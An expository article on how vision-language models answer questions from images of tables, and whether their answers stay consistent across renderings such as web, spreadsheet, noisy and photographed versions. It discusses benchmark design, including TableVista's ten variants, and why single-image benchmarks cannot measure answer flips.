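# Do vision-language models give the same answer to the same table when its appearance changes?

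## How a model answers a question from a picture of a table

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input; many papers call it a multimodal language model. Table question answering is the task of answering a question from the contents of a table. The two meet whenever someone gives such a model a screenshot, a scan or a phone photo of a table and asks about the figures in it. Suppose that a firm with two branches keeps this record:

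| Branch | 2024 | | 2025 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Orders | Returns | Orders | Returns |
| North | 412 | 36 | 455 | 41 |
| South | 397 | 31 | 430 | 52 |

One question about the table is how many orders the branch with fewer returns in 2024 took in 2025. South had 31 returns and North had 36, so the answer is South's 2025 orders, 430. Answering the question takes a comparison and then a lookup. It also requires reading a two-level header, because "Returns" appears twice and the two columns differ only in the year above them. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) would class this as a reasoning question, as opposed to a retrieval question, which requires only finding the right cells. They make this distinction in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of 277 papers.

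### From picture to tokens

The model does not work on the picture as the user sent it. The service that hosts the model may shrink the image first. Software then cuts it into small squares, called patches, and a neural network called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, the visual tokens. The language model takes these together with the words of the question and produces its answer one token at a time. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, write the process in a form close to this:

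p(answer | image, question) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, f(image), question)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the answer and f is the vision encoder. All the model's information about the table is in f(image). Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *InterTab* that standard models compute f(image) once, before reasoning starts, so they cannot look more closely at an unclear cell later. Their system lets the model crop a region of the image during reasoning and encode it again.

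Patch sizes differ between vendors. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the Claude models, a patch measures 28 by 28 pixels and uses one token, so an image of width w and height h uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens. A screenshot of 1000 by 1000 pixels uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the service scales down any image that exceeds 2,576 pixels on the long side or 4,784 tokens. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. For its GPT-6 Astra, the "high" detail setting allows 2,500 patches, so it reduces an image of 2048 by 2048 pixels to 1600 by 1600. The default setting keeps the full size but rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches.

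How much this matters for a digit depends on the size of the whole picture. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven current models on random five-character codes in ten text sizes, on plain grey canvases from 1024 to 8000 pixels wide. They estimated the text height at which each model read half the codes exactly. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a low reasoning level, that height was 4.2 pixels on the smallest canvas, 6.5 on one 4096 pixels wide and 12.0 on the largest. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the same reasoning level and its "high" image setting, it rose from 4.2 pixels on the smallest canvas to 13.2 on the largest.

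In a 4000 by 3000 photo of the branch table taken from some distance, with digits only 6 pixels tall, Sonnet would probably misread more codes of that size than it read correctly. If the user cropped the same photo to the table, at 1,200 pixels wide, the service would not resize the crop and the digits would be well above the threshold. The effect of resolution is established for isolated codes, but not for tables.

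Spacing and position could disturb the tokens because they determine where the patch edges cut through the characters. Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, studied this with DeepSeek-OCR, a model built to transcribe images of text. It made almost no errors on images with little text. At middle densities, the number of errors varied widely between images with the same amount of text. The team then shifted the badly read images in steps of two pixels, across the width of one patch, and kept the best reading of each. This removed nearly all the errors at middle densities, but no shift helped at higher densities. Because the team kept the best of several readings, the experiment shows that the characters were recoverable, but not that any particular shift is an improvement.

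Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, found a related effect with grids of coloured squares. They trained a small network to read the grid directly from the vision encoder's output, and it recovered squares inside a patch better than squares split by a patch edge. Neither team used tables. Their results suggest little or no effect for a sparse table in large type, but a small change of margin could plausibly change the answer for a dense page of numbers.

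### Reading the digits

The model has to read the digits in a cell, such as "31", correctly from the tokens. The choice of font can interfere with this, and there is good evidence that it does for ordinary text. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, rendered exam questions and mathematics problems as images in four styles and gave seven models only the images. Changing the style changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. A handwriting font caused nearly all of the loss, while a monospaced font and inverted colours had little effect. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) also found that standard typefaces gave generally stable results, while a brush-script font lowered the score of Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct on a test of general knowledge. It is therefore well established that unusual fonts can lower accuracy, but doubtful that changing from one office font to another does.

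Sun and colleagues also note that an earlier study by Sprang and colleagues found no effect of font. They say the results differ because the earlier study measured whether a model's responses stayed consistent, while theirs measured whether the answers were right.

Vendors warn about compression and rotation but give no error rates. Anthropic cautions that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read and that Claude may make mistakes on rotated or low-quality images. OpenAI lists small text and rotated text among its models' weaknesses.

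A single misread digit can make the answer wrong. If the model reads 31 as 37, North appears to have fewer returns and the model answers 455, which is also a figure in the table. *TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that shows every table in ten visual variants, describes a real case. GPT-5.4 had to compare 15.2 for men with 11.8 for women and then look up another figure for the lower group. It correctly answered 22.9 from a clean rendering, but in a simulated phone photo it misread 11.8 as 15.8, so it chose men and answered 16.3. Its written reasoning was otherwise sound and gave no sign of the misreading.

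### Tying a cell to its headers

After reading 31 correctly, the model must still connect it with "South" on the left and with both "Returns" and "2024" above. If it uses the other "Returns" column instead, it compares 41 with 52, picks North and again answers 455. Li and colleagues show a model making this kind of error in a football table of 16 rows and 16 columns. When prompted to write out its reasoning, the model identified the right row and column but then took the value from the adjacent column, whose abbreviated header differed by one letter.

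Two experiments on grids without any table content suggest that gridlines give models limited help. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), models had to locate a marked cell on a game board. Printing the coordinates along the edge raised accuracy by 12.5 to 71.7 percentage points, while drawing grid lines changed it by between −0.8 and +9.6 points. Three quarters of the wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct named a cell directly beside the target, so the model may have miscounted. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) found a negligible benefit from gridlines when Claude Opus 4.6 transcribed grids of filled and empty squares by inspection alone.

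A table's headers may serve the same purpose as printed coordinates, in which case missing lines would do limited harm. However, *INDOTABVQA* (2026), a benchmark of Indonesian documents, reports that borderless tables were the hardest because the model has to infer rows and columns from white space. The bordered and borderless tables also had different contents, which may account for part of the gap. It is therefore plausible but unproven that removing the lines from a given table changes the model's answer.

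Camera angle affects the same step. Pure rotation occurs only when the camera sensor is parallel to the page, as *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents* (2025) explains, so a hand-held photo usually has perspective distortion as well. In *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), a test of software that transcribes photographed documents, a strong tilt made parallel lines of text appear to converge, and curved paper altered the spacing between them. A row of the branch table would then no longer run along a level band of patches, and the model could move from the South row to the North row partway across. The distortion follows from simple geometry, but the claim that switching rows causes wrong answers about tables is an inference from document transcription.

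### Comparing, looking up and answering

Once the model has found the right cells, it still has to find the smaller number and carry the branch name over to 2025. How well it does this depends heavily on whether the user prompts it to give only the answer (direct output) or to write out its reasoning first (chain of thought). On TableVista, Yang and colleagues measured 72.1% for GPT-5.4 with direct output and 95.6% with chain of thought. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.8% and 86.0%, though for that model the team also switched from the "Instruct" version to the "Thinking" version. Newer models have since replaced both, but with differences this large, a score on a table benchmark means little unless the prompting mode is reported with it.

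Appearance may also affect this step. Sun and colleagues found that models wrote outputs 5 to 19 times shorter when a problem was given as an image instead of as text, and that they often left out the intermediate calculation. The experiment compared text with images on general problems and did not test whether models reason less about a spreadsheet view than about a web page.

Researchers mostly score answers by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as the reference answer, usually after software has standardized capitals and spaces. This rule is easy to apply but sometimes too strict. In *TableVista*, a second model, GPT-5-mini, reviews every answer that fails the string comparison. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used exact match after light clean-up, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored below the smaller 8B model in the same family. Much of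 that gap disappeared under looser matching, so the larger model had lost some points because of its phrasing. Exact match can also distort a comparison between images. If a model answers "430" to one picture and "430 orders" to another, exact match records a change even though the content is the same.

### Text input and image input

A table can also reach the model as text, in the form of HTML, Markdown or LaTeX source. Text doesn't pass through a vision encoder or get resized, and the font has no effect. HTML can explicitly specify that the cell "2024" spans two columns. An image drawn from that source contains the same words and numbers, but the model has to go through all the steps above to read them. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) either puts the HTML in the prompt as text or draws an image from the same HTML, so the content and structure are identical and only the representation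 differs.

Jiang and colleagues show that when software extracts a table from a photo as text, it can misalign rows and columns, flatten a two-level header or drop a colour that carried meaning. The result may still look like a valid table.

How much a model's score drops when it reads a table as an image instead of source text depends on the model. Ahsan and colleagues asked each model 700 questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. With HTML as the source, Gemma-3-27B scored 53.4% on text and 46.1% on images, while Gemini-3-Flash-Preview scored 65.7% and 65.4%. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored slightly higher on images (47.9%) than on text (45.9%). These scores are low partly by design, because half of the questions are ones that GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had together answered correctly in at most three of six attempts.

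Comparisons of images with text also have to use the same model for both. In an older experiment in *Texts or Images?*, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025) tested the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 on reasoning questions about large tables, again without worked examples. The vision-language version scored 46.5% from images and 46.8% from text, while the text-only version scored 29.2% from text. On those questions, the vision-language version's higher score came from the model rather than from the use of images.

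### The same table, the same answer

The test compares a model's answers to different images of the same table, with the text version at most as a reference point. A model shown the branch table as a web page, a spreadsheet window and a photo of a printout should answer 430 each time. Yang and colleagues require identical answers despite changes in layout, style or orientation, which assumes that the changes don't alter the correct answer. Models can't be expected to repeat their answers perfectly even when the image stays the same. When Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their eye-exam images a second time, between 84% and 100% of the repeated readings gave the same code, depending on the model and setting.

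Someone who photographs an invoice gets one answer from one picture and has no second version to compare it with. Someone who pastes in a screenshot of a wide spreadsheet may not know that the service has shrunk it. According to Anthropic's figures, a 3840 by 2160 screenshot is reduced to 2576 by 1449 pixels for newer Claude models and to 1456 by 819 for older ones, which leaves the text at little more than a third of its original height on the older models. The model does sometimes warn the user. In a further test with small objects in large photos, Vohra and Xu found that in about half of the cases where the detail had been lost, Claude and Gemini models replied that they could not tell. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of such cases, and the Claude models in 5% to 9%.

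## When two images show the same table

Testing whether a model answers consistently requires a rule for which images count as the same table. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives a formal rule for charts, which applies to tables with small changes.

### The definition

Let D be the data and q a question with an exact answer a*(D, q), which a program can compute from the data and the question alone. Let R be the renderer, the software that turns data into an image, and let θ stand for the style settings, such as font, colours, gridlines, cell spacing and image size. A render-equivalent set consists of the images

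xᵢ = R(D, θᵢ), for i = 1, …, K

The K images, called variants, differ only in θ. The correct answer does not depend on θ, so all K variants share it.

For the branch table, D is the eight figures, each with its branch, year and heading. The correct answer to the earlier question, a*(D, q), is 430. A blue web page and a grey spreadsheet window both show D. If someone mistypes 31 as 37 while copying the figures into the spreadsheet, the two images will still look like the same table, but the correct answer for the spreadsheet will be 455.

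A photo depends on a camera as well as a renderer, so its θ also has to include the capture condition, meaning the light, the angle and the shape of the paper. A tester who printed the table still knows D exactly. If two images were found separately, such as a screenshot from a company's website and a photo of its printed report, someone has to compare their cells before treating the images as variants.

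Two images can be equivalent for one question but not for another, so the definition includes the question. Most of the hard cases below arise for this reason.

### Same answer, legible information, equal work

The definition guarantees only that the correct answer stays the same. Khanbayov and Kurban count resolution among the style settings, which, taken literally, would allow a branch table 20 pixels wide. The correct answer would still be 430, but nobody could read the table. A usable test therefore also has to require that a careful person could work out the answer from each image. The variants should also take about the same amount of work, with similar numbers of cells to search, steps to carry out and words to read.

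The meaning of a failed test depends on which condition is missing. If the correct answer has changed, the model should change its answer too. If the information is illegible, the model should say it cannot tell, and a correct answer is luck. If one variant requires more work, two different answers are still inconsistent, but the tester cannot attribute the inconsistency to appearance alone, because the model might have failed just as often on a clean image with an equally laborious question.

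In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) rendered exam questions and mathematics problems, not tables, as images and checked their legibility in two ways. They looked at the images at the lowest resolution, 50 dots per inch, to confirm that a person could read every font. They also asked each model to transcribe the images, and separately analysed the questions whose letters and digits it had transcribed perfectly.

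The human check shows that the information is in the image, which is what equivalence requires, while the transcription check shows that a particular model can read it. Requiring images to pass the transcription check before they enter a consistency test would be too strict, because it would exclude cases like GPT-5.4's misreading of 11.8 as 15.8, which are among the failures the test is meant to catch. The transcription check is more useful for finding the causes of inconsistent answers. Even on perfectly transcribed questions, GPT-5-mini with chain of thought gave the same answer to the text, image and mixed versions of a question only 90.7% of the time. Colour and resolution also affected the models' performance when they had read the text correctly.

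Equal work is the hardest condition to establish. Testers have to judge it from the task itself or from how human readers perform. If they used the model's own accuracy, any drop would count as proof that the variant was harder, and no model could ever fail the test.

Shuffling the rows of a sorted table keeps the answer the same but makes it harder to find. If a table lists nations in order of gold medals, for example, anyone can find the nation that won the most by looking at the end of the list. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) found that Neural Programmer, an early system that worked on tables as data rather than images, often got such questions right by exploiting the row order. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a perturbed version of the same dataset.

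In a newer experiment, the amount of work did stay the same. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, gave models text tables with faulty rows and asked which rows contained errors that mattered to a question. GPT-5 Mini, replying in a single response without running code, found all of these rows in 43.9% of cases when they were near the beginning of the table and in 60.6% when they were near the end. A careful reader has to inspect every row in either case, so the difference is a weakness of the model. The task was finding errors in text tables, though, so the figures do not apply to answers read from images.

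### Hard cases

**Masked cells.** Masking cells that a question doesn't depend on can make the task easier without changing the answer. If the tester blacks out the 2025 "Returns" column of the branch table, the answer is still 430 and every figure it depends on is legible, but the model can no longer confuse the two "Returns" columns. If the tester also blacks out North's 2025 orders, 430 is the only number left under its heading, and the model can skip the comparison. A question about total returns in both years depends on all the returns, so the tester could not mask any of them. Strictly, a masked image also falls outside the set because it shows less data.

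**A table in separate blocks.** The same table can be split, with the 2024 columns in one block and the 2025 columns in another further down the page. If both blocks list the branch names, the reader finds South in the upper block and then again in the lower one. If the lower block has no names, the reader has to assume the rows are in the same order and count down to the second line. A person can still find the same answer, but it takes more work, especially in a table with forty rows. An error here may come from losing track of the row between blocks, so the split is a reasonable test of layout but a poor test of style.

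**Reordered rows.** Whether a tester may shuffle the rows depends on whether their order is part of D. If D is an unordered collection of records, a question about "the first row" has no answer in D. If D is an ordered list, shuffling changes D. In both cases, the tester has to leave the question out. *RobuT* (2023), a test of text-based systems, therefore left out questions such as "what is the last region listed on the table?" before shuffling rows and columns.

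*The Power of Order* (2026) looked for questions that depend on row order by searching for the words "first", "last" and "top", then had people verify the matches. A keyword search alone would flag "Who was the first winner?", which has the same answer in any row order if the table gives the dates. It would also miss "Which branch comes below North?", which depends on the order but contains none of the three words. Zhang and colleagues add that the header must stay in place and that dates and ranks must move with their rows.

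Shuffling a table's rows can change how hard a question is even when the answer stays the same. *RobuT* reports that the answers in WikiTableQuestions, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia tables, often come from the first three or last two rows. A random shuffle therefore tends to move them towards the middle, where a reader who scans from either end takes longer to reach them. *TableFormer* (2022) shuffled the tables in two standard test sets and called such changes "answer-invariant", which is accurate but doesn't mean that the questions stay equally difficult.

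A spreadsheet can store one number and display another. If a column is too narrow, Excel may show a row of hash signs instead of the number, so the image no longer contains it. Rounding also removes information, but is harder to notice. Suppose the average order is worth 12.46 in North and 12.54 in South. A web page with two decimals shows that South is ahead, but a spreadsheet set to one decimal shows 12.5 for both. The spreadsheet image is still legible, but it can't be used to tell which region is ahead.

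The simplest remedy is to define D as the values visible on the page rather than those in the file. The web page and the spreadsheet then belong to different sets for the question about average orders, but they can still belong to the same set for a question about returns. *SEAM* (2025), a benchmark that pairs images with text notation for the same content, had a similar problem with chess, because the text notation records whether a player may still castle and a picture of the board does not always show this. The paper calls perfect equivalence "a theoretical ideal", although the mismatch affected very few cases.

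If the firm prints provisional figures in red, a black-and-white copy is a fair variant for the question about orders, but not for the question of which figures are provisional, because the red is then part of the data. *TABLET* (2025), a large dataset of table images, keeps the original look of tables from the web and includes a test set with questions that depend on both visual and tabular content. Restyling those tables could remove the answer. Removing irrelevant colour may do little harm. In *SEAM*, converting the images to greyscale changed performance by at most 3.1%, though those images were not tables.

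**Translation.** *MInfoVisQA* (2026) translates the words in charts and tables while keeping the data and the meaning of each cell the same. The answer 430 stays the same, but an answer such as "South" becomes a different word, which exact match would count as a change. The model also has to know the other language. Translated tables are useful for comparing languages, but they are not variants under the definition because their text has changed.

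A model normally receives the question as text alongside the image. If the question is part of the image instead, the table and the correct answer stay the same, but the question must also be legible and the model has to read it. If the model misreads the question, it may answer a different one. In one simulated photo from TableVista, GPT-5.4 read the figures correctly but missed the word "largest" and named two sectors where the question asked for one. Errors like this are weak evidence of how well a model reads tables.

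### How TableVista builds its set

Changing very little is a cautious way to avoid most of these problems. Ahsan and colleagues convert each table to HTML, Markdown and LaTeX with the same row and column order, then produce one image from each with standardized font size, padding and width. They render the HTML and Markdown in a browser and the LaTeX via a PDF. The three images are nearly equivalent, but they cover only a small part of what users send. The formats are also not interchangeable for every table. Plain Markdown has no merged cells, so the branch table would need headings such as "2024 Returns", and the reader would no longer have to combine two levels of headings.

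TableVista is much broader. Yang and colleagues began with 14 public datasets, including WikiTableQuestions and FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. They put every record into one format with the table, any accompanying text, the question and the answer. About 100,000 candidates remained after a first round of AI-assisted cleaning.

GPT-5 then labelled each candidate. It recorded the table's layout and size, rated the richness of its information from 1 to 5, scored how much the question relied on lookup, aggregation, arithmetic and logic, and counted the reasoning steps. Twelve graduate students in technical fields checked these labels against the model's written reasoning and corrected mistakes.

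The team sorted the candidates into five structural types and filled a quota for each:

| Structural type | What it contains | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | An ordinary grid | 300 |
| Text-Mixed | A table with accompanying text | 300 |
| Complex | Multi-level headers or merged cells | 1,000 |
| Long | Many rows or columns | 700 |
| Multi-Table | Two to five related tables | 700 |

Within each type, TableVista favored rich tables and questions with many steps, and it discarded 97% of the candidates. The 3,000 remaining questions refer to 4,449 tables, which average 15.3 rows and 6.6 columns. The branch table would count as Complex because of its two-level header, but its question is shorter than most. A question that draws on many cells gives a model more chances to misread one, so this selection probably makes the effects of appearance larger than they would be in a random sample of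 everyday lookups.

Next, the annotators rephrased 2,264 of the questions without changing the answers, partly so that a model could not rely on having seen the originals in its training data. They replaced the other 736, which were too easy, with new questions that combine at least two skills over several steps. All answers are short phrases or numbers, which makes them easier to compare across variants.

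Finally, software drew each question's table in ten ways, which gives 30,000 images. Four variants change the rendering style:

- **Web** resembles a table on Wikipedia.
- **LaTeX** imitates the typography of academic papers.
- **Excel** imitates a spreadsheet window with a dense grid.
- **Custom** uses one of ten themes with different fonts and colours.

A browser draws all four styles, including LaTeX and Excel, and adjusts its window to fit the whole table. The Excel images are therefore imitations and may not show the rounding and hash signs of a real spreadsheet. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the images are less like actual spreadsheet screenshots.

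Four more variants start from the Web image:

- **Noise** applies random combinations of speckle, lower resolution, tilt and a translucent watermark.
- **Structural Noise** fades the gridlines or warps the table but preserves the text.
- **Partial** splits the table into separate blocks along its structural boundaries.
- **Missing** masks cells, with annotators confirming that the rest are enough to answer the question.

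The last two variants put the question inside the image. **Screenshot** shows the question, any accompanying text and the table in one window. **Photo** uses software to add perspective distortion and moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen.

### How the team checked the images

In the first check, the team replaced 14 questions whose images had unworkable proportions or exceeded the input length limit.

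They then adjusted the strength of the effects for each of the ten variants. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 images, checked whether a person could still answer the question, and changed the settings until this was true of 97.2% of the images. With the settings fixed, annotators went through all 30,000 images and regenerated 912 (3.04%) because the effects had damaged the content. That is close to the 840 bad images that a 2.8% failure rate would predict, so the 97.2% describes the images before the final repair, and the published set should be better.

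Four of the twelve annotators did the visual audit, or about 7,500 images each if they split the work equally. At that volume, they would probably notice a block that had lost its header, but they could more easily miss a decimal point blurred by the lower resolution.

As a last check, two annotators independently reviewed 300 of the 3,000 questions with all their variants. Six questions needed minor corrections, a disagreement rate of 2.0%. Given the sample size, the true rate for the whole benchmark could plausibly be between about 1% and 4%. Many of the remaining errors would have little effect on the differences between variants, because a wrong reference answer is wrong for all ten images. An error confined to one image, such as an illegible cell in the Noise variant, would affect them more.

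These checks are good evidence that the correct answer is the same across the variants and that people can find it. They are weaker evidence that the variants are equally difficult, because although the reviewers considered difficulty, the published statistics cover answerability and corrections, not how accurately or quickly people answer from each variant.

The software can also fail to produce the intended variation. Khanbayov and Kurban discovered that an export error had silently made the software draw all their charts with one plotting library instead of two, which had reversed one of their conclusions. People who check only whether the question can be answered from each image would miss such an error, because every image would pass.

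### Which variants meet all three conditions

If work means the number of cells to search, steps to carry out and words to read, the ten variants compare as follows with the Web image:

| Variant | Same answer and legible | Work compared with Web | Meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX, Excel, Custom | Yes | Equal | Yes |
| Noise, Structural Noise | Yes, after repairs | Equal, but harder on the eyes | Yes, with reservations |
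| Partial | Yes, after repairs | More: the reader has to connect the blocks | No |
| Missing | Yes, but with less data | Less: fewer cells to search | No |
| Screenshot, Photo | Yes, after repairs | More: the question is in the image | No |

Web, LaTeX, Excel and Custom form the clearest render-equivalent set. If a model answers 430 for one of them and 455 for another, a difference in the work required cannot explain the change, although some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs on the same image.

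It is debatable whether images altered by Noise or Structural Noise still show the same table. A person needs the same cells and the same steps to answer, but may have to squint at a speckled digit or follow a row without its line. Someone who counts that visual effort as part of the task would exclude both. There is a good case for keeping them in a test of everyday use, since people read slightly tilted or faded tables without changing their answers.

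Partial images belong in a test of layout because users do send tables in pieces, and a wrong answer on one after a correct answer on the Web image is a real inconsistency. But the loss of accuracy reflects both the changed appearance and the extra work of reading a table in pieces, and TableVista's results can't separate the two effects.

Missing should be treated separately from the other nine variants because the software seems to draw it from altered data. The data file that Yang and colleagues released stores a second version of each table under the name "table_missing". With direct output, GPT-5.4 scored 84.8% on Missing and 73.6% on the Web images. Including Missing raises the model's average over the variants from 70.7% to 72.1%. Averaging all ten therefore makes the model look slightly more robust to changes in appearance than it is.

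Screenshot and Photo both contain the question and the same text in the same arrangement, and the model receives the same instructions for both. The difference between them is therefore the fair measure of the simulated camera effects. Neither matches the Web image, so a comparison of Photo with Web also includes the effect of moving the question.

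## Why a benchmark with one image per table cannot detect the failure

Testing whether a model answers consistently requires showing it the same table in more than one style. A benchmark with one image per table cannot do this, even if it contains thousands of tables in many styles. Most table-image benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 paired each question with a single image because they were designed to measure how well models read tables at all.

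### How earlier benchmarks made their images

Older datasets such as WikiTableQuestions store tables as text, so testing vision-language models on them requires converting the tables to images. For 750 WikiTableQuestions questions in *TableVQA-Bench*, Kim, Yim and Song (2024) applied Wikipedia's own style sheet to the stored HTML and took screenshots. Because the models' training data might have included such images, they also wrote software that draws tables with random fonts, colours, borders, padding and JPEG quality. They used it for another 250 WikiTableQuestions questions and for 250 true-or-false statements about Wikipedia tables. The remaining 250 questions concern tables from company reports, which already existed as images.

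Each question normally has one image, but 250 questions may have two. Kim and colleagues write that they sampled the 250 questions for the random styles from the Wikipedia-style set. If so, comparing a model's answers across the two images would test its consistency, but the paper gives only an average score for each group.

*Multimodal Table Understanding* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMTab, a much larger collection built from 14 public datasets. It has about 49,000 test items on 23,000 tables. Scripts drew 71% of the collection's tables as web pages, 19% as Excel sheets and 10% in a Markdown style, with some variation in fonts and cell colours. The team varied the appearance mainly to keep models trained on the images from overfitting to one look. Each item still pairs a question with one image.

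*RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 708 complicated tables from public data platforms and 3,752 questions about them. The tables are provided as LaTeX, HTML and PNG. The model reads the LaTeX and HTML as text, so the only image of each table is the PNG, which was converted from an Excel file. The benchmark therefore compares text with an image, not different images of the same table. On fact-checking questions with chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 60.3% from LaTeX and 43.4% from the PNG.

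The "structure comprehending" questions in RealHiTBench come closer to a consistency test. Wu and colleagues swapped parts of a table and asked the same question about both versions. But they report average scores, not how often the two answers matched, and the swap changes the table's structure rather than its style.

*TABLET* recovered the original look of Wikipedia tables by retrieving each article as it stood at the time of the older dataset, finding the table that best matched the stored text, and taking a screenshot. When no table was at least 70% similar to the stored text, it used a plain rendering of that text instead. The finished dataset has one image per question, but one experiment tested a model on both the original look and a plain rendering.

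### Checking the published comparisons

Yang et al. and Ahsan et al. each compare earlier benchmarks in a table of ticks and crosses. Neither table has a column for the number of images per question, so the entries are easy to misread.

| Benchmark | Entry in TableVista's comparison | Entry in TABVERSE's comparison | What the benchmark's own paper describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableVQA-Bench | No visual diversity | Text and image aligned | Several styles; one image per question, possibly two for 250 questions |
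| MMTab | No visual diversity | Not listed | Three styles; one image per question |
| RealHiTBench | Not listed | Text and image aligned | One image per table version, plus text formats |
| TABLET | Discussed in the text only | Not listed | One image per question; two in one experiment |

The crosses in TableVista's comparison are fair if a tick means that the same question appears in several styles, but they are misleading as a description of the images, since both TableVQA-Bench and MMTab contain several styles. In TABVERSE's comparison, a tick under "aligned" means that a text version and an image have the same content, not that the benchmark has two images of one table. The same comparison lists MMTabQA, a benchmark of tables with icons and symbols, twice with different ticks, so at least one row must be wrong.

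### The argument

The case against using these benchmarks to test consistency has four steps:

1. A benchmark with one image per question collects one answer to each question from each model.
2. Inconsistency is a relation between two answers. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it answers 430 to one picture of the branch table and 455 to another.
3. The benchmark therefore cannot contain a case of inconsistency, however many questions it has.
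4. The only comparison left is between different tables in different styles. If those tables also differ in source, size or difficulty, a gap between their scores cannot be assigned to style.

Let c(t, s) be 1 if the model answers correctly when shown table t in style s, and 0 otherwise. A consistency test needs both c(t, web) and c(t, spreadsheet) for the same t. A one-image benchmark records c(t, web) for some tables and c(t, spreadsheet) for others, but never both for the same table.

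Asking several questions about the same image doesn't detect the failure either. If a model answers that South had 31 returns and then that North had fewer, its answers may contradict the table or each other, but the table looked the same both times.

The third step is a matter of logic, but the fourth depends on how a benchmark assigns its styles. In MMTab, a table's style mostly depends on the dataset it came from. Tables from WikiTableQuestions appear as web pages, those from HiTab (statistical tables with multi-level headers) as Excel sheets, and those from TAT-QA (financial reports) in the Markdown style. Zheng and colleagues trained a model called Table-LLaVA and tested it without worked examples, asking for the final answer in a fixed format. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 18.4% on WikiTableQuestions, 12.8% on TAT-QA and 10.1% on HiTab.

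The datasets behind these figures differ in content and image size as well as style, so the figures can't show whether spreadsheets are harder to read than web pages. The same model scored 57.8% on TabMWP, a set of school mathematics problems that MMTab also draws as web pages. That is a gap of 39 points between two datasets in the same style, so the content of the tables and questions must matter a great deal. Size could also explain the HiTab score, since Zheng and colleagues note that HiTab's images are relatively large and may lose information when the software shrinks them for the model.

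TableVQA-Bench has the same problem in a less obvious form. With a prompt adjusted to produce answers in a suitable format, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, scored 42.5% on the Wikipedia-style questions and 52.0% on the WikiTableQuestions items in random styles. Random fonts and borders are unlikely to make tables easier to read. Kim and colleagues also gave the tables as HTML text to five language models, so the style of the picture could not affect their scores. All five scored higher on the random-style group, by margins ranging from 1.5 points for GPT-4 to 12.9 points for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The random-style group therefore seems to contain easier questions, which could account for some or all of GPT-4V's gap.

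Comparisons between whole benchmarks are even weaker evidence. In *MMTABREAL*, Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 real tables that include charts, maps, icons and colour coding, and report drops of 20–40% relative to existing benchmarks. The tables' unusual appearance may explain part of the drop, but the tables and questions also differ from those in the earlier benchmarks.

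Sorting tables by appearance within a benchmark has the same weakness. *TABLET* ranked tables by a visual complexity score and compared accuracy across levels. The score counts merged cells, fonts and embedded images, and a table with many merged cells probably also has a more complicated structure to reason about.

### Large benchmarks with mixed styles

One objection to the fourth step is that with enough tables and styles, the differences between tables average out. This is a good objection if the benchmark assigns styles at random, because the tables in each style group are then similar on average, like the treated and untreated patients in a drug trial. If the groups are large and a model scores lower on the spreadsheet group than on the web group, the style is the likely cause.

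The reply doesn't help with flips, meaning changes of answer between two variants of the same question. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tables and tosses a coin to show each one as a web page or a spreadsheet. Two models would behave as follows if they saw every table in both styles:

| Tables the model would answer correctly | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In both styles | 800 | 600 |
| Only as a web page | 0 | 200 |
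| Only as a spreadsheet | 0 | 200 |
| In neither style | 200 | 200 − 200 = 0 |

Both models would score about 80% on the benchmark and on each style. Yet Model A never goes from right to wrong when the style changes, while Model B does so on 400 of the 1,000 tables. A larger benchmark would estimate the 80% more precisely but would still not distinguish the two models. A user who sends one screenshot has the same chance of a correct answer with either model, but Model B's answer depends on a style the user probably never thought about.

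A tester who collects several answers but keeps only the total can also miss the failure. Ahsan and colleagues, for example, set the difficulty labels in TABVERSE by counting how many of six attempts at each question were correct. Two models had each answered from three images, so a count of three could mean that one model was right every time and the other wrong every time, or that both models were right on some images and wrong on others. Distinguishing these cases requires the separate answers.

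### A near-perfect score

A score near 100% leaves little room for inconsistency only across the kinds of images that were tested. If a model answered every question correctly from web pages, its accuracy on spreadsheets or photos would still be unknown. Two models with similar scores on clean images can also differ on other images. With direct output, Yang and colleagues measured 55.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 55.2% for Gemma-4-31B on web-style tables, but 54.0% and 44.2% on simulated photos that also contained the question.

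The reply is stronger when the benchmark mixes styles at random. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be correct, so every flip involves at least one error. If a model has an error rate of e, averaged over K equally common styles, the share of tables with a flip is at most K × e. An error rate of 2% therefore allows flips on at most 4% of tables with two styles and 20% with ten. The two models above are 80% accurate, so their limit with two styles is 40%, which Model B reaches.

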